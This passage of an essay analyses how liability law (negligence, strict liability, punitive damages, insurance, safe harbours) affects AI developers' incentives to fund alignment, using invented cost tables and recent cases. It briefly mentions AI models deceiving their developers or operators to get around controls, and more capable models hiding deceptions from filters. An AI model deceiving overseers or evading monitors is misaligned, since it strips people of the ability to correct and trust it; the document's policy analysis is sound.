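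A company can obey an order to install a filter, but the filter may not work, and a judge is badly placed to design a better one. A court could therefore require regular tests and order the company to withdraw the feature if too many harmful outputs get through. For the hardware shop, that might mean having an outside expert ask the chatbot 10,000 questions about cleaning every month. If the chatbot recommended a dangerous mixture more than once, the shop would have to stop it from giving advice about chemicals, but it could still answer questions about paint.

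## What the rulings do to a developer's incentive to invest in alignment

A court that orders monthly tests decides how much checking the company does. Most courts decide only who pays for an injury after it happens, and leave the developer to choose how much to spend on preventing the next one. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys the standard economic model of that choice.

### How liability is supposed to work

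A company spends x on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm h, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, and the best level of care minimises this total. The company instead minimises x plus the damages it expects to pay. Liability gives it the right incentive if both calculations lead to the same level of care.

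Suppose the developer behind the hardware shop's chatbot fears one kind of accident, a wave of poisonings that would cause $100 million of harm. It has four options. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Safety work | Cost | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, no liability | Developer's cost, negligence | Developer's cost, strict liability |
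|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A filter | 2 | 5% | 5 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| The filter and alignment training | 4 | 2% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| The filter and much more training | 7 | 1% | 1 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The third option is best for society. Without liability, the developer does no safety work, because the work only costs it money. Under negligence, a court that knew these figures would set the standard of care at $4 million. Spending that amount would be the developer's cheapest choice, because it would have to pay for the accident only if it spent less. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the accident however careful it was, and spending $4 million is again its cheapest choice.

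Under strict liability, a court only needs to measure the harm and establish who caused it, but under negligence it must also work out what the developer did and should have done.

Negligence and strict liability also differ in whether the developer releases the chatbot at all. Suppose customers pay $5 million a year for it, which is all it is worth to anyone. Under negligence, the developer spends $4 million and earns a $1 million profit, although the chatbot costs society $6 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1million, so it would keep the chatbot off the market. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the harm that AI agents do to third parties. This example suggests that companies could take the right amount of care with each agent and still run too many of them.

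### Changing one assumption at a time

The model assumes that courts see everything, that companies can pay, and that they pay for every harm. The result of the same example changes when one of these assumptions fails.

| What changes | Spending under negligence | Spending under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4 million | $4 million |
| The court can judge the filter but not the training | $2 million | $4 million |
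| The developer has only $50 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| The developer has only $20 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| The law excuses half the accidents as unforeseeable | $2 million | $2 million |

A filter is easier to judge than alignment training because it has an installation date, a log and a measurable catch rate, while training consists of many choices about data and methods that few outsiders understand. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, a precaution that courts can't observe and so can't include in the standard of care. If the court judges only the filter, the developer can escape liability by spending $2 million on it and skip the training. Under strict liability, the developer keeps the training because it would otherwise pay for the accidents that training prevents.

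From an alignment perspective, this is a good argument for strict liability, though it is a little weaker for models than for drivers. Experts can rerun a model in a way that nobody can replay a driver's attention, so a court can see the results of training even if it can't assess the method.

Courts can also misjudge the care they do see. Suppose a developer that spends the full $4 million still has a 50% chance of losing in court after an accident. Its expected damages are then $1 million (half of 2% of $100 million), and it would pay up to another $1 million to be sure of winning. Shavell shows that moderate errors like this tend to make companies take too much care. But a developer might spend the extra money on documents that impress a judge instead of on a safer model.

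A developer also can't lose more than it is worth, however much harm it does. For a developer worth $50 million, moving from the filter to the third option under strict liability cuts its expected loss by only $1.5 million, less than the extra $2 million it would cost. Under negligence it still spends the $4 million, because that frees it from the claim. Neither rule gives a developer worth $20 million a reason to invest. The filter would cost it $2 million and reduce its expected loss by only $1 million.

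Character Technologies, the developer in the Garcia case, is now an example of a developer with limited assets. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs, while CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", so it isn't clear how much the lawsuits contributed. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's technology. *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (Dent, 2026) reported on 3 December that a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was buying the rest.

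Disney had asked for the bankruptcy so that it could buy the technology without inheriting the lawsuits, according to a Wired report relayed in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026). Bankruptcy doesn't spare the owners the cost, since creditors, who may include injured families, are paid before shareholders. But the families can share only what the sales bring in, and the next startup's founders know that they can't lose more than their company is worth.

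The last row of the table shows what happens if the developer is excused from liability for half the accidents because nobody could have expected them. Under strict liability, moving from the filter to the third option again saves the developer only $1.5 million. Under negligence, a court that ignores those accidents when setting the standard of care will require only the filter. Shavell adds that courts may struggle to tell which accidents were foreseeable.

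### Whether it pays not to look

Shavell also points out that excusing unforeseeable accidents "reduces the incentives of injurers to become informed". Suppose a developer could spend $1 million studying whether its safety training still works in very long conversations. If the study finds a problem, the developer has to pay for a fix or explain to a jury why it ignored its own report. If it skips the study, it may be able to say that nobody could have foreseen the harm. California's ban on the autonomy defence doesn't change this, because defendants there can still argue that a harm was unforeseeable.

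The law gives developers a good reason to run well-known tests but a much weaker one to discover new kinds of failure. A developer can't plead ignorance of what a reasonable search would have found, so skipping a common test leaves it no better off than running the test and ignoring the result. But it can still plead ignorance of hazards that such a search would have missed, which are the ones original alignment research is meant to find.

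Ignorance also helps a defendant when the claimant must prove actual knowledge, as claimants often must for punitive damages. In *Benavides*, Tesla's records of 23 strikeouts helped to show what it knew about George McGee. A company that kept no such records would have given the jury less reason to punish it.

American evidence law removes part of this problem. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a safety improvement that a company made after the injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without such a rule, a company might put off fixing its product until the lawsuit was over. But the protection has several gaps:

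- A claimant may use the improvement for other purposes, such as proving that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it.
- The rule covers only improvements that come after the claimant's own injury. A fix in March therefore gets no protection in a suit by someone whom the old version injures in April.
- Many federal courts admit the investigation that led to the improvement, as opposed to the improvement itself.
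- California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims, which the ChatGPT death cases include.

The gap for investigations matters most for alignment research, because a report on why a model failed is often the research itself. A company can keep some of this work confidential under legal privilege, but then other researchers can't learn from it.

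Legislators have partly addressed this problem by requiring some developers to write documents they might otherwise choose not to have. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Such incidents can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a substantially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

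The published frameworks may also become evidence. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties in SB 53, but injured people can cite a framework in a negligence suit, as they can any other safety policy. This gives developers some reason to promise less. The frameworks also concentrate on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so they may contain little about a chatbot that gives bad advice on cleaning a bathroom. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from journalists but doesn't clearly keep them from a claimant who requests them in a lawsuit.

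Abungu's proposal to relax the foreseeability requirement would directly weaken the reward for ignorance. But Abungu gives developers little credit for trying to understand their models. Abungu answers the objection that companies invest heavily in interpretability (research into how a model works internally) by saying that they are reacting to problems they created and that this work comes second to performance. That may be historically accurate, but it would make an unfortunate legal rule, because a developer that can't improve its legal position by studying its model has one less reason to study it.

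### Custom, warnings and restrictions

A developer that only has to match the market average, as the Hangzhou court required for ordinary errors, gains no legal advantage by exceeding it. If every competitor uses only the filter, the developer in the example can stop spending at $2 million. It may even prefer that nobody does better, because each improvement raises the average it will have to match next year.

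Defenders of a custom-based standard can answer that the average level of safety changes over time. A developer that finds a cheap way to make its model safer can advertise it, win customers and leave its rivals below the standard, so the fear of falling behind may push all of them to make their models safer. Courts can also reject a careless custom, as Learned Hand did with the tugs that had no radios.

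How much competition encourages companies to make products safer depends on what buyers know about the risks. According to Shavell, if buyers can observe the risk of each company's product, companies take proper care even without liability. If buyers know only the average risk, no company can charge more for being safer, so without liability none of them spends anything on safety. A bank buying a chatbot for 10,000 employees can run its own tests, but a teenager choosing a companion app can't. Competition for customers also does little to protect a person whom a chatbot defames, because that person isn't a buyer.

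Warnings create a similar problem. If a disclaimer costs $50,000 and protects a developer as well as a $2 million fix does, the developer will choose the disclaimer. *Walters* may seem to encourage this, since OpenAI's warnings supported two of the three grounds on which it won.

But the reader in *Walters* knew that ChatGPT could invent things, and American product liability law is generally less generous to companies that rely on warnings. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* says that a company that can reasonably design a danger out of a product should do so instead of leaving a significant risk and warning about it. Warnings don't cure a defect under the EU directive either. A warning can still be the better precaution when the user can check an answer more easily than the developer can prevent the error. A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a case exists, but no developer knows how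 to stop a model from ever inventing one. The incentive is worst where the reader can't check the answer, or where the error harms someone other than the reader.

Restrictions raise a different problem, because a developer may be worse off for building them. The D.C. Circuit treated the limits that Anthropic had trained into Claude as evidence of a supply-chain risk. Suppose training a model to refuse certain tasks costs $2 million, prevents $3 million of expected harm, and carries a 5% chance of losing a contract worth $100 million in profit. The expected loss on the contract is $5 million, which raises the developer's total cost to $7 million, so it will probably leave the restrictions out.

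However, a developer can't reduce its control by leaving restrictions out. It decides how the model behaves whether it trains the model to refuse a task or lets it comply. In *Getty Images* and *GEMA*, the developers were responsible for what their training had produced, even though nobody had intended it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also concerns only government purchasing and isn't final.

The penalty also applies only to restrictions that a powerful customer dislikes. An army wants software that reliably does what its operators intend, so it has good reason to pay for that kind of alignment. The ruling may therefore affect the kind of alignment work developers do more than the amount. A developer that wants military contracts has more reason to study how to make a model follow instructions and less reason to study when it should refuse them.

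### Proposals to change the incentives

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that ordinary damages can't deal with the worst risks from AI, because most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate the victims. A developer has little reason to fear a trillion-dollar judgment, because it would go bankrupt long before paying and the courts might no longer be working. Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages when smaller accidents reveal the same danger.

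Suppose releasing an agent with a particular weakness creates a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 million, and the developer will never pay most of it. The same weakness also creates a 1% chance that the agent deceives its operators in a smaller way and causes $1 million of damage. Ordinary damages for the smaller incident cost the developer an expected $10,000. If a court added $100 million in punitive damages, the developer's expected cost would rise by $1 million, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

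Shavell thinks punitive damages generally do more harm than good, but makes an exception for injurers who often escape liability. If a company pays for only one in ten of the harms it causes, damages should be ten times the harm. Weil's proposal extends this reasoning to a harm for which nobody could ever collect damages.

The proposal is part of a larger framework. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two obstacles in current law: the need to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping tigers, activities that courts consider so dangerous that even careful people are strictly liable for the resulting harm. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a 2026 talk that added a requirement to buy liability insurance,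 in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

One objection is that developers would learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. For example, a filter might catch minor deceptions but miss those of a more capable model that hides them better. The developer would then avoid the punitive damages, and everyone else would lose the warning that small accidents provide. In a discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a real danger and replies that the damages formula should give heavy weight to how closely the two risks move together. Damages would be high for accidents that a developer can prevent only by making the model more trustworthy, and low for those that a simple patch would stop.

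That answer is right in principle, but to apply it a court would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If one expert puts that chance at one in a million and another at one in 10,000, the award in the example could be $100 million or $10 billion. The Constitution also limits punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be lawful, and the award in the example is 100 times those damages. Legislators could instead charge a fee before release, which would avoid that limit but still require the same estimate.

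According to Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly be a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil disagrees, arguing that liability addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Shavell's work supports each side in part. Liability has an advantage because developers usually know more than regulators about which precautions are worthwhile, but it is weak when injurers can escape suit or can't pay. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell finds that using both is generally better than using either alone.

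Others would keep negligence as the main rule. Herbosch thinks it should be adjusted for AI rather than replaced. Negligence preserves an incentive to take care for companies that couldn't pay the whole claim. It also lets a developer win a case because it was careful, which strict liability does not. Its weakness is that courts have to be able to recognise careful alignment work.

A safe harbour would make that easier by protecting any developer that takes certain steps. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish specified documents about the model. A California bill, also from 2025, proposed some protection from injury suits for developers whose models a private body had certified.

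The objection to a safe harbour is much the same as the objection to custom. A developer that has met the conditions gains nothing by doing more, and the conditions are likely to favour documents and tests that a certifier can easily check. They may also go out of date quickly, since good tests for a chatbot reveal little about an agent that runs for days.

A narrower protection might do more for research. A US law from 2005 lets hospitals share reports on medical errors with patient-safety organisations without those reports becoming evidence in most lawsuits, while patients can still obtain their medical records. Legislators could protect a developer's investigations into why its models misbehave in the same way, as long as claimants could get the conversation logs and rerun the model. Developers would then have less reason to avoid investigating, but could still be held liable for the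 harm. The protection would also make it harder to prove that a company knew about a danger and ignored it, so the law would need an exception for such cases.

### Insurance

Most companies insure against lawsuits, so liability's effect on them depends partly on their insurers. Shavell finds that insurance preserves the incentive to be careful if insurers can observe a company's precautions and charge less for better ones. If they can't, the company pays the same premium however careful it is, so insurance makes it less careful.

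Insurers have begun to respond to AI, partly by excluding it from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, drafted optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers had asked for them, according to the Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The exclusions apply to general liability policies, the ordinary cover that a business like the hardware shop would have. The law firm Jones Day (2026) told policyholders that adoption could be widespread. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering company directors, professional errors and the management of other people's money.

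Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that insurers were still deciding what to do and that customers might have the most influence through what they agree to buy. Carrier Management (2026) quotes a prediction that some insurers will cover AI for an extra premium instead of excluding it.

Whether an insurer excludes AI or charges a premium to cover it affects a developer's incentive to invest in alignment. If the shop's policy excludes AI, the shop has to bear the loss itself, so it may demand a safer model or a promise that the developer will pay. But a small shop can't pay for a serious lung injury, and the customer may get nothing. An insurer that covers AI has to estimate how often the model fails. If it charges $500,000 a year to insure one model and $300,000 to insure a more reliable one, developers can see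 that the extra reliability saves $200,000 a year in premiums. To set such prices, insurers would need good data on failures, which they don't seem to have yet. Weil's insurance requirement would face the same problem, and if no insurer would sell the cover, the requirement would become a ban.

### How developers have responded so far

Character.AI made its largest change while several lawsuits were pending. In October 2025 it announced it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November, and limited them to two hours a day until then. Fortune (2025) reported that the company attributed the change at least partly to pressure from regulators. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' suits. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings, and the terms were undisclosed, so other developers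 can't tell how much money better safeguards would have saved the companies.

Despite the change, Kentucky sued the company in the same month. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) cited the company's announcement of the new limits and objected that they applied only to users who reported being under 18. A company might conclude that a partial improvement attracts criticism, though changing nothing would surely have attracted more.

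On the day the Raines sued in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls the next month. In October it announced that advice from more than 170 clinicians had helped it reduce the model's unsatisfactory answers in mental health conversations by 65% to 80%.

In October 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites this rating in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) to argue that Congress should impose a duty of care and make developers publish safety tests for minors. The group points out that no federal law specifically requires such testing and that companies can quietly drop voluntary safeguards.

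The timing suggests that the lawsuits had some effect, but regulators, journalists and legislators were also pressing these companies at the time. The Federal Trade Commission was questioning seven companies about chatbots and children. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The state sought to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Such a claim could matter more to a manager than a larger claim against the company.

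### Evidence from other industries

Economists have better data on older products. In a 1993 paper on American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared companies' research spending with their product liability costs. Higher liability costs were associated with more spending on research into products when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. For the average company in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%.

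Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a case at the harmful end of that range. Around 1990, the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a small amount of material for each implant. DuPont and other large suppliers then cut back their sales to implant makers. Galasso and Luo reported in 2022 that patenting of medical implants fell sharply relative to patenting of other medical devices, although the suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly. If developers of general-purpose models reacted similarly, they might refuse to serve hospitals or schools instead of making their models safer to use there.

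Their study of medical scanners is more relevant to alignment because it examined what kind of research companies did. In late 2009, newspapers reported that CT scanners had given some patients far too much radiation. Companies then produced more inventions for controlling the dose. The pressure came from public alarm as much as from lawsuits, but the study suggests that a well-publicised danger can redirect research towards reducing it.

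None of these studies measures anything like alignment research. Patents on dose-control systems are easy to count, but alignment spending is hard to measure because developers publish little about it and often disagree about what counts as alignment. Researchers also lack a comparison group. Galasso and Luo could compare implants with devices that didn't need the same suppliers, but every large AI developer has faced much the same lawsuits at much the same time. Comparing countries would hardly help, because a developer usually sells the same model in all of them.

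The changes at Character.AI and OpenAI also show why not every safeguard should count as alignment. Age limits, parental controls and hotline messages are visible, quick to add and easy to describe to a judge. They can save lives, but an age limit doesn't change how the model behaves with people still allowed to use it. OpenAI's retraining did change the model's behaviour, but the model may not do better in situations unlike those it was trained on, such as a philosophical conversation that turns to suicide after several weeks.

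Researchers who study how models generalize want to know when good behaviour in training will carry over to untested situations. A developer can spend millions on this research and have nothing to show a jury, and a failed experiment produces no new safeguard. Even strict liability would reward the research too little, because other developers can use the published results. If a $20 million research project prevents $10 million of harm at the company that funds it and $90 million at its competitors, society gains a net $80 million. But the company saves only $10 million in damages, so it would not fund the project.
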